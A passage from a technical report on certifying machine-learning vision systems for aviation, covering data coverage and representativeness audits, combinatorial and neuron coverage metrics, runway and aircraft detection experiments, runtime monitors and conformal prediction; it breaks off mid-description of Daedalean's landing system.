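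Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked LARD's 12,212 training images against almost the same domain and found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside it. They could check only the six geometric parameters because the data set doesn't record weather or lighting. Cappi and colleagues had found that the training images span the whole range of approach positions. Both findings can be true because a data set can have images in every part of a domain and still have many outside it.

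The 7,868 images show only 27 runways. Dario and colleagues put all images of each runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway are too similar to count as separate evidence. An auditor measuring how well the data set covers runway appearance should likewise count 27 examples.

### Nominal, edge and novel data

Kaakai and colleagues also classify individual data points by their position relative to the domain. Their example is a learned component for take-off, specified for speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Too few take-offs from below sea level have been recorded, so the designers restrict the model itself to altitudes of 0 feet and above.

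| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits at once | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that cannot occur in practice | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
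| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, stored as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Apparently inside, but only because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warmer air than the model was designed for |

An auditor should count nominal, edge and corner cases separately, because the model must behave correctly in all three. The total should exclude infeasible corner cases, because otherwise the data set could never reach full coverage. Inliers make coverage look better than it is. For example, the faulty record in the table counts as a take-off from 2,000 feet that never took place.

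Outliers can show that the domain is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so their records would fall outside the domain even though the flights were normal. Either the product is not meant for cargo aircraft, or the specification must extend to about Mach 0.5. For this reason, Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers from service.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

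Experts can often state the limits of a single parameter, but they struggle to say how several depend on one another, especially where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore compute the domain from recordings. Drawing the tightest convex outline around the recorded points isn't good enough, because it may enclose conditions that never occur. Their method has four steps:

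1. Place a smooth bump on each recorded condition xᵢ. Its height αᵢ(x) is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance.
2. Combine the bumps into a single score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
3. Count a condition as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Recordings that were held back set this threshold, given an agreed rate of wrongly excluded conditions.
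4. If a condition known to lie outside still scores too high, shrink the bump that contributes most, and repeat until it no longer does.

For example, suppose the data set contains approaches recorded at sun elevations of 10 and 14 degrees, and each bump is 2 degrees wide. At 12 degrees, each bump has a height of 0.61 and the combined score is 0.85. At 20 degrees, the combined score is 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 would put 12 degrees inside the domain and 20 degrees outside it.

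The method merges repeated recordings of the same condition before it draws the domain, so the domain shows which conditions occur but not how often. Deriving the domain from the training data and then checking whether the training data cover it would be circular, because every recorded point would fall inside. A developer would learn more by deriving the domain from the flight recordings of aircraft already in service and checking the training images against it.

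### Counting cells, pairs and triples

Once the parameters have limits, an auditor can divide each parameter's range into levels and count the samples in each combination of levels, called a cell. Ten parameters with five levels each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. LARD's 12,212 training images could fill at most 0.13% of them.

The result also depends on how the auditor divides continuous parameters into ranges. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) points out that these parameters must be reduced to a finite set of values before anyone can count combinations. A detector that fails when the sun is between 3 and 5 degrees above the horizon could pass an audit whose lowest range is 0 to 15 degrees, because a single approach at 12 degrees would count as covering that range.

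Nobody can fill ten million cells, so testers often check smaller combinations instead. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a data set. With t = 2, full coverage requires every valid pair of levels, such as a wet runway with a low sun, but the other eight parameters can take any value. This needs far fewer tests because each approach has a value for all ten parameters and so contains 45 pairs.

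Ten parameters with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Covering them takes at least 25 approaches, because each approach shows only one combination for any two parameters. If a tester picks the levels for n approaches uniformly at random, the probability that a given combination is missing is (24/25)ⁿ. At n = 173, the expected number of missing combinations drops below one, so some set of 173 approaches must contain them all.

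| Combinations to cover | Number | Minimum number of approaches | Random approaches until fewer than one is missing on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,125 | 25 | 173 |
| Triples | 15,000 | 125 | 1,198 |
| Groups of four | 131,250 | 625 | 7,360 |
| All ten values | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | about 157 million |

The 173 random approaches would still miss about a quarter of the triples and more than 99.99% of the cells. If the detector fails only on a wet runway with a low sun and worn markings, the approaches might easily include no such case.

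A combination also counts as covered once it appears in a single approach, which is too few to measure an error rate. For each pair of values, 300 error-free approaches are enough to show an error rate below 1%. Collecting that many for every pair takes at least 7,500 approaches, which is feasible. But the 300 approaches for a pair are spread over all the levels of the other eight parameters, so only about 60 of them contain any particular third value, and only two or three contain a particular combination of three further values.

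The case for testing only small combinations of inputs comes from conventional software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs would find more than 90% of failures, and warns that some faults appear only in larger combinations. This makes sense for hand-written code, where a fault usually depends on a condition involving a few variables, like the height, gear and silenced horn in the landing-gear warning. A neural network has no such conditions, and its output can depend on every pixel. The 90% figure may not hold for networks, so covering all pairs or triples is a sensible minimum but doesn't show that the remaining combinations are safe.

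*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a related measure, *set difference* coverage, which compares two data sets by the combinations that one contains and the other lacks. A developer with six months of flight recordings could list every pair of conditions that appears in the recordings but not in the test set. The list is useful even if nobody knows how often those conditions occur.

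### Coverage without representativeness, and the reverse

Two test sets of 1,000 approaches each show how far apart the two properties can be:

| Surface and sun | Service, per 1,000 approaches | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, high sun | 850 | 250 | 849 |
| Dry, low sun | 100 | 250 | 101 |
| Wet, high sun | 49 | 250 | 50 |
| Wet, low sun | 1 | 250 | 0 |

Set A covers all four conditions, but its proportions are far from those in service, with a total variation distance of 60 percentage points. Reweighting can correct this. Set B's proportions are within 0.2 points of those in service, but it contains no approaches to a wet runway with a low sun, and no calculation can supply the missing result. A random sample of 1,000 approaches from service would have a 37% chance of missing that condition.

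Set B would even meet a common definition of representativeness, adopted by Cappi and colleagues, which requires a data set to cover the full range of each parameter and match its specified distribution. In set B, 5% of the runways are wet and 10.1% of the approaches have a low sun, exactly as in service. Checking one parameter at a time would reveal nothing wrong, so an audit also has to compare combinations of parameters.

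A data audit also needs an independent reference to compare the data set with. Cappi and colleagues assumed that LARD's test set represents the domain faithfully, and compared the training set with it. Runways had similar positions and sizes in both sets, but the training images and most of the test images came from the same generator. The match therefore shows that the generator worked consistently, but doesn't show that its images resemble real approaches. In the real footage, runways tended to appear further towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison of synthetic and real images for future work.

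### What EASA's MLEAP project tried

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to run a broad trial of audit methods. The project, called MLEAP, lasted two years. Its final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the contractors' opinions, which do not bind the agency. The contractors worked on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control radio, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks. They reviewed more than 80 references, then tested the most promising ways to assess a data set's completeness and representativeness.

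| Method | What it examines | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool | Blurred, duplicate and mislabelled images | Damage | Found blur and near-duplicates; all three label warnings were false |
| Principal component analysis | How images spread out when reduced to two dimensions | Damage | Revealed sparse lightning data, but not the reason |
| Uncovered patterns | Rare or missing combinations of labels | Radio | Found gaps, such as women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents |
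| Entropy | Variety of pixel values and labels | Damage | Useful as a coarse check |
| Neuron coverage | Which parts of the network the images activate | Damage | Hinted at representative data |
| Feature space characterisation | Where images lie relative to the centres and boundaries of classes | Damage | Inconclusive |
| Risk-based review | Proportions compared with what experts expect | ACAS Xu, radio | Depended on the experts' categories |

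Some of the encouraging results are based on very little data. The lightning data set had 28 training images, 6 validation images and 3 test images. After the contractors added 20 altered copies of each original, the principal component plot looked much fuller, and they took this as a sign of greater completeness. But the copies added no new lightning strikes. The contractors also measured neuron coverage on the original lightning test set and inferred "a good degree of representativeness", though three images are hardly enough to support that.

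The entropy results are also doubtful for another reason. The contractors concluded that the images were simple because their entropy averaged about 7 bits, compared with a maximum of 19.6 bits or more calculated from the number of pixels. If they used the usual 256 grey levels, the maximum is 8 bits, and the averages are close to it.

The ACAS Xu review shows how much an audit depends on outside knowledge. The table has 94,404,960 entries and covers its whole input range by design, so its completeness was not in question. To judge representativeness, the reviewers arbitrarily called distances of more than 2,000 feet "safe" and divided shorter distances into three levels of risk. About 95% of the entries were "safe", and one risk level had no entries. The reviewers attributed this to their choice of categories but refused to change them to fit the data, because the categories should come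 from expertise about the task. They were right to refuse, but without statistics on real encounters nobody can say what the proportions should be.

MLEAP also examined generalisation and robustness. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues write in *MLEAP Final report* that generalisation bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. Two attempts to compensate for unbalanced ACAS Xu data did not clearly improve generalisation.

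Galibert and colleagues compared three families of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical tests suit most properties but need carefully prepared data. Formal proofs give stronger guarantees, but mostly for small regions around particular inputs. Field trials and benchmarks are the most practical, but they provide less confidence and may suit only less critical functions. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the three.

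They also propose a six-step development process. The developer audits the data, designs a model to suit the data, trains and evaluates it with measures tied to the real task, and goes back to the data if the model falls short. After installation, the developer tests the model again in the target system and repeats the checks whenever the system's requirements change.

On data, EASA's report describes the whole field as having "a low degree of maturity". It advises developers always to use more than one method, with some applied before training and others after. One of the main obstacles is the lack of reliable information about how often things happen in operation, and van Dijk's argument depends most on this information. As a first step, the report suggests that developers document whether and how they ensured that their data are complete and representative, and that experts judge the reasoning.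 After two years of work, the project could not offer a score that an applicant could cite to prove that its data are good enough.

### Parameters that nobody listed

A data set can score 100% on every listed parameter and still lack a condition that matters but isn't on the list. Suppose the list for the runway detector includes light, weather and surface type, and every runway in the data has dark tyre marks where aircraft touch down. The audit would show full coverage. But if an airport resurfaces its runway, the marks disappear, and the detector may fail because it had learned to rely on them.

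Kaakai and colleagues call such cases novelty data and explain that monitoring in flight may not catch them, because developers who knew how to detect the relevant feature would have made it a parameter. A monitor can sometimes detect the consequences, but only if the output goes outside its permitted range, and a plausible but wrong runway position would stay within it.

One remedy is to have a separate team collect data at other airports and in other seasons, without using the list of operating conditions. If experts examine 300 independent approaches and find no relevant condition missing from the list, the zero-failure rule implies that fewer than about 1% of approaches contain such a condition. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 approaches. Independent collection therefore exposes common omissions well but is likely to miss rare ones, and it works only if the experts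 recognise the missing conditions when they see them.

Experts can also review the list itself. Cappi and colleagues asked which features people rely on to recognise a runway. They classed features as essential (such as the four-sided shape and the main markings), helpful (such as a control tower or tyre marks) or irrelevant (such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation). They suggest using explanations of the network's correct detections to find features that the experts overlooked. If the network relies on vegetation, the developer should change the data or retrain. False alarms can also reveal features to add to the list. If the detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, the developer can look for cars and central barriers in the data.

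The third remedy does not require anyone to name the conditions. A neural network converts each image into a long series of numbers, its *features*, and a program can measure how far a new image's features lie from those of all the training images. A large distance suggests that the image contains something unfamiliar. But the features capture only differences that the network has learned to represent. If they don't capture tyre marks, images of runways with and without the marks will lie close together. Distance is also an imperfect guide to errors because, as Dario and colleagues explain, a model may handle unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. In MLEAP, features computed from speech did not yield useful results.

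### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Other researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network. *Neuron coverage*, introduced in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore, is the share of the network's units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a conventional program's statements that the tests execute.

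High neuron coverage turned out to be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated almost all the units, and notes that unusual inputs can still reveal new behaviour after coverage reaches 100%.

Stricter criteria have not predicted faults much better. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tried seven criteria on six combinations of model and data set with five sizes of test set, 210 configurations in all, and concluded that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

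*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a coverage criterion modelled on the condition tests that DO-178C requires at level A. It compared the coverage of 200 test sets, each with 1,000 images, with their share of adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to make the network err. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images (rank correlation −0.54). Five simpler criteria showed no clear positive correlation either. Deliberate attacks differ from the fog and glare that affect an aircraft camera, so the 210 configurations are probably more relevant evidence for aviation.

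Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a more basic problem in a leading recent criterion, which measures how widely the units' outputs vary. If two test inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a unit, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls although the test set has grown. The criterion's designers had avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a developer cannot tell when to stop testing.

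Measures based on the inputs look more promising. Kim and colleagues describe *input domain coverage*, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. The tester then counts combinations of these numbers, as an auditor counts combinations of weather and light. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. The developer does not have to name the parameters, because the autoencoder learns them from the available images. But if none of those images contain snow, nothing in its training would lead it to learn a feature for snow, and a high score would not be evidence that the data cover snowy approaches.

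## Controlled experiments: how vision models perform when conditions change

A data audit can show that a test set has few night landings, but not whether the runway detector has trouble at night. To find out, researchers keep the model frozen, change one condition and compare the scores. If everything else stays the same, that change caused any drop in score. Reweighting combines the scores for each condition with how often each condition occurs in service. These experiments can't measure those frequencies, because the experimenters decide how many night images to include.

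Most of the studies report *average precision* (AP). The detector draws a box around each object and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together) exceeds a threshold. AP combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, and a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Researchers usually average AP over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so a low score can mean that the detector missed runways or only that its boxes fit loosely. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, tested a detector that scored 0.70 on this average but 0.97 at the 50% threshold. AP is therefore not a failure probability, so a safety analyst can't use it in a fault tree.

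### From synthetic to real runways

Real landing images are scarce, so developers train largely on synthetic ones. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced the data set that Cappi and colleagues later audited. Its first version had 14,433 synthetic training images and only 103 real images, all reserved for testing. Five runways appear in both the synthetic training images and the real footage, so a tester can keep the runway the same and change only the source of the image.

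In *YOLO-RWY*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) used a later version of the dataset, with more than 1,800 real images. They trained a small detector, with about three million parameters, on synthetic images alone, then tested it on synthetic images, ordinary real footage and difficult real footage.

| Image size in training / testing (pixels) | Synthetic | Real, ordinary | Real, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
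| 640 / 640 | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |
| 640 / 1,280 | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 |
| 1,280 / 1,280 | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.489 |

The first two rows show results for the same weights at different image sizes. When Li and colleagues tested at the larger size, the gap between synthetic and ordinary real images shrank from 15 points to 4. Many of the real frames are 3,840 pixels wide, so reducing them to 640 probably left distant runways too small to find. Most of the loss in the first row therefore came from image size, and a lack of realism may explain very little of it. The real footage also differs from the synthetic images in weather and camera position, which could explain some or all of the remaining 4 points.

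Li and colleagues also compared network designs, and the designs that scored better on synthetic images did not always score better on real ones. One design for combining image features gave the largest gain on synthetic images in its comparison but did worse than the standard design on every real test set. A developer with only synthetic test images would have chosen that design. The scores on real images are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the real test sets to decide how often to distort images during training.

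Bougacha and colleagues isolated the effect of the image source more cleanly. They specified aircraft positions at 260 airports and rendered each one with five tools, three based on satellite pictures and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Using half of the airports for training and half for testing, they trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings, five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources.

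The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The detector trained on images from every source had the best average score. The variety probably helped, but this detector also had several times as many training images as the single-source detectors, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. All the test images were synthetic and showed clear weather, so a poor score on satellite-based images doesn't prove that the X-Plane detector would fail at a real airport.

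Developers can also compare a simulator's images directly with real ones. *PASS* (2026) describes a comparison of 404 simulated and 469 real approach images, in which most of the simulated images matched the intended kind of scenery, such as coast or city. Even when the scenery matches, a detector may respond to differences in texture that the comparison ignores.

### Day and night landings

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, had real images of the same airports by day and by night, which most researchers lack. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, they trained a standard detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 American airports and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night images from eight other airports. They also trained the same design twice more, once on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator, covering 199 airports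 and half of them night scenes, and once on the real and simulated images together.

| Training images | AP by day | AP at night | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 | 43.4 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 | 14.3 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 | 23.4 |

The first detector lost three quarters of its score at night. Chigot and colleagues had no real night images in any training set, but training on simulated ones was apparently enough to recover most of the loss. They give no night score for a detector trained on synthetic daytime images, so some of the improvement may come from the 180 additional airports rather than the simulated darkness. A detector trained only on X-Plane images also did about as well on real daytime landings as one trained on real images, which qualifies X-Plane's poor results in the LARD 2.0 tests.

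The experiment bears on van Dijk's argument because it separates coverage from representativeness. Half of the synthetic images showed night, regardless of the share of night landings in service, and the detector still benefited. But measuring the remaining gap of 14 to 23 points required real night images. That gap is a rough estimate because the test included only eight airports. A more elaborate way of mixing the images scored 43.8 at night, but a difference that small could easily come from the random seed.

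### TaxiNet and the aircraft's own shadow

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect weaknesses.

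In more than 4,000 simulated runs, Fremont and colleagues varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the testers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failed run they repeated succeeded, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

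Performance was poor in the early morning, which dim light could explain. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the runway was easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. This is unusually strong evidence that the shadow was the cause, and only a simulator can provide it, because nobody can remove a shadow from a real runway without also changing the sunlight.

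They then retrained the network with the same number of images and the same settings, but drew the images from the full range of test conditions.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |

Better data alone made a large difference, as van Dijk would expect. But the retrained networks still failed in about one run in six, with training and test images drawn from the same distribution. Because the data were representative, the test result was meaningful, and it showed that the system was not good enough.

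These percentages are not failure rates in service. The original network usually steered the aircraft off the runway when it started between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it, just before an intersection with another runway. Fremont and colleagues spread starting points evenly over 2,000 metres, so only about 7.5% of runs began in that stretch. An aircraft taxiing the full length of the runway would pass the intersection every time.

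*SAVER* (2024) describes a test in which an aircraft using TaxiNet started five metres off the centreline, with random noise added to each pixel of the images. After 100 metres of taxiing, it could not be relied on to be within one metre of the line with 90% probability. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) examines a different network, which classifies objects on the runway. It reports that brightness changes had little effect on how often a verifier could prove the network's answer stable, but that the verifier could do so much less often as noise increased.

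### Spotting other aircraft

In *AVOIDDS* (2023), Smyers, Katz and colleagues studied the detection of other aircraft in flight, again with X-Plane images. They trained one detector on 64,800 images from four regions, with six kinds of cloud cover and times of day from 8:00 to 17:00. They trained another on 6,944 images from Palo Alto alone, with few clouds and no late afternoons. They then used both detectors to steer a simulated aircraft through 8,640 encounters, each of which would have ended in a near-collision without evasive action.

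| Test condition | AP, trained on all conditions | AP, trained on easy conditions | Near-collisions, all | Near-collisions, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 0.865 | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Boston | 0.885 | 0.722 | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 0.772 | 14.0% | 15.7% |
| Reno | 0.865 | 0.719 | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 0.657 | 14.9% | 18.1% |
| Clear sky | 0.856 | 0.687 | 15.8% | 18.8% |

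The second detector was trained on about a ninth of the data, so some of its losses may be due to the smaller training set rather than unfamiliar conditions. But a general shortage of images would not explain why it lost 16 points in Boston and only 3.5 in Palo Alto. It lost only 4 points in Oshkosh, even though Oshkosh was as unfamiliar as Boston. Its training data included clear skies, but it still lost 17 points on them, presumably because most of the clear test images came from other regions or hours. An engineer could not have predicted these losses from a list of the conditions in the training set.

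The type of error changed too. In the late afternoon, the second detector found 93% of the aircraft and the first found 90%, but almost a quarter of the second detector's reports were false, compared with less than 1% of the first's. AP also did not reliably indicate the danger. It fell four times as much in Boston as in Oshkosh, but near-collisions rose by about the same amount in both places.

Smyers and colleagues gave each kind of cloud cover an equal share of the images, so an estimate of the overall rate would need reweighting. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), written at the aviation company Xwing, calls for the applicant to supply the expected share of each condition. It also calls for final test images from separate flights, preferably collected by an independent party.

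### What ordinary photographs add

Two test sets can differ even if their makers follow the same instructions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set as faithfully as they could, and existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new one. They attributed the loss to slightly harder images, not to years of tuning on the original test set. An applicant who collects runway images twice by the same procedure could see a similar difference in accuracy, and it would be unclear which set better represents conditions in service.

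Other researchers degrade images by measured amounts. Smyers and colleagues cite ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 75 corruptions. Leading models of the time did worse on it. A tester can increase blur or noise step by step and see where performance becomes unacceptable, which could help set the limits of an operational design domain. Large pretrained models tend to hold up better, as the larger model in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment did on pixelated images.

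Miller, Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that, across many models and data sets, accuracy before a shift in conditions often has a nearly linear relationship with accuracy after it. Some artificial corruptions and a set of medical images broke the pattern. Where it holds, a developer can pick the better of two models without testing them in the new conditions, but still has to test there to measure how much accuracy is lost. The designs that improved on synthetic runways but did worse on real ones show that a developer can't assume the pattern will hold.

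### How an out-of-distribution detector decides

The system needs an *out-of-distribution detector* to meet Van Dijk's requirement that it recognise unfamiliar inputs. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The simplest score is the network's own lack of confidence, but networks can be confidently wrong. Another is the distance between the new image's features and those of the training images. A third is disagreement, either between several networks or between repeated runs of one network with random units switched off. *DrIFT* (2024) reports that a score based on such repeated runs rose as the shift increased and AP fell, in a drone-detection data set with fourteen kinds of scene. Switching off random units also makes the output random, unless the developer fixes in advance which units to switch off.

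Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. Suppose the scores of familiar approaches follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar approaches follow a bell curve with the same spread and mean 2. An unfamiliar approach then scores higher than a familiar one 92% of the time. The last two columns assume that one approach in 1,000 is unfamiliar.

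| Threshold | Familiar approaches flagged | Unfamiliar approaches missed | False alarms per 100,000 approaches | Correct alarms per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 15,900 | 84 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 5,000 | 64 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 1,000 | 37 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 86% | 100 | 14 |

If every alarm makes the aircraft abandon its landing, an airline would be unlikely to accept more than the 1% in the third row. At that setting, the detector misses most of the unfamiliar approaches. To choose a threshold sensibly, the developer needs to know how often unfamiliar conditions occur, which is the same number that was missing earlier.

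### Unusual images and actual errors

Dario and colleagues noted that errors do not always coincide with unfamiliar images. Suppose a runway detector fails on 10 of 100 unfamiliar approaches and 30 of 9,900 familiar ones. A flawless out-of-distribution detector would reject all 100 unfamiliar approaches, 90 of them needlessly, and let through 30 of the 40 failures. Counting the errors among the inputs a monitor accepts is therefore a more useful test than measuring how well it detects unfamiliar images.

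*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* describes a monitor for TaxiNet that aims at failures directly. The 2023 study proceeds in four steps:

1. Calculate, for a given runway, hour and cloud cover, every starting state from which TaxiNet would eventually steer the aircraft into failure.
2. Render the camera image for many states, and label it an anomaly if the state belongs to that set.
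3. Train a second network to recognise the anomalies.
4. Test it at an hour and at airports that were absent from its training.

The monitor was trained on images of three runways at 9:00 and 21:00. At 17:00 and at two new airports, it tended to be overcautious. It had learned that some views that lead to failure by day are safe at night, because the centreline lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. A monitor that flagged whatever looked unlike a daytime runway would have flagged these views at night and missed them by day. Many of the anomalies the trained monitor flagged contained ordinary runway markings that TaxiNet misidentified as the centreline.

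A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), compares this approach with two simpler ones. Labelling images by the size of the network's error did not identify the system's failures well, probably because the controller can tolerate some errors. Disagreement among several networks did not predict the failures accurately either. The original approach worked better, but it requires simulating the failures first, so any gaps in the simulator carry over to the monitor.

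Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check the network's output instead of its input. Their network locates several points on the runway and estimates its uncertainty about each. They adapt a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more signals than it needs can test whether they agree. The system rejects the result if no single aircraft position fits all the points within their estimated uncertainty. This can catch a misplaced point in an ordinary image, but it would not catch an error that shifts all the points to where they would appear from a different position.

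### Conformal prediction and exchangeable data

A system can also attach a margin to every output instead of rejecting doubtful ones. *Conformal prediction* sets the size of this margin from the errors that a frozen model made on a separate calibration set. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the boxes that two detectors drew around LARD runways. In a typical landing system, the next stage crops the image to this box and locates the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can make the position estimate inaccurate.

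The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate α, the share of boxes that may fail to contain the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues used 30%. Each of the four sides gets a quarter of this allowance, or 7.5%. With 999 calibration images, the calculation for the left side is as follows:

1. Measure how far the true left edge lies outside the predicted one in each image. (The value is negative if the edge lies inside.)
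2. Sort the 999 values and take the 925th smallest.
3. Move the left side of every future box outwards by that amount.

If a new image is *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The error therefore falls within the first 925 places at least 92.5% of the time. This leaves at most a 7.5% chance of error for each of the four sides, or 30% in total, so the box has at least a 70% chance of containing the whole runway. This result does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

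Between 74% and 77% of the widened boxes contained the runway, slightly more than the target because errors on different sides often occur together. The sides of the better detector's boxes moved outwards by about nine pixels on average. Before widening, that detector scored 97% on the standard measure but below 1% when a box had to contain the entire runway to count. Widening the boxes raised the stricter score to 57%.

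A 30% error rate is far too high for a landing system, and lower rates need much more data. Step 2 needs at least 4/α − 1 calibration images, because with fewer, the required place in the ranking does not exist. For α = 10⁻⁵, that is about 400,000 images. They should also come from separate approaches, because frames from one approach are not exchangeable with frames from another.

Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use. Only 103 of the 2,315 images in their test set were real, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects performance on synthetic images. If the images they used for evaluation had the same mix, the widened boxes could have failed on every real image and still reached 77% overall by succeeding on 81% of the synthetic ones.

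A change in the share of foggy approaches can invalidate the guarantee, as it can an ordinary test result. If the widened box contains the runway in 99.5% of clear approaches and 50% of foggy ones, the error rate rises from 1% to more than 5% when the share of foggy approaches rises from 1% to 10%.

A developer who knows that fog is the problem can calibrate separately for fog and clear air, widening the box more in fog. The guarantee then holds in each condition, however often each occurs in service. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% in fog would take at least 399 separate foggy approaches, and the aircraft would have to recognise reliably when it is in fog.

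## Flight tests and design studies of runway vision systems

Before a pilot or autopilot uses the output of a runway network, conventional software turns it into a position, smooths it and decides whether to display it. An error at any of these steps can mislead the pilot. Studies of complete landing systems can find such errors, which tests of a single network miss, but they include far fewer landing approaches.

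### How Daedalean's landing system works

From September 2020 to September 2021, Daedalean and the FAA studied a camera system that guides light aircraft towards a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's design, its data and a day of test flights in Florida. Van Dijk, who made his "red herring" remark two months into the project, co-wrote the paper. The study shows how far his company, Daedalean, got with the fourth step of his argument.

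The operational design domain includes daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, at least 4 kilometres of visibility, and approach paths between 2.5 and 8 degrees steep. The system guides the aircraft from 2 nautical miles before the runway to 0.3:

1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second.
2. One network, the detector, finds runways in the images, and a conventional program tracks them from image to image.
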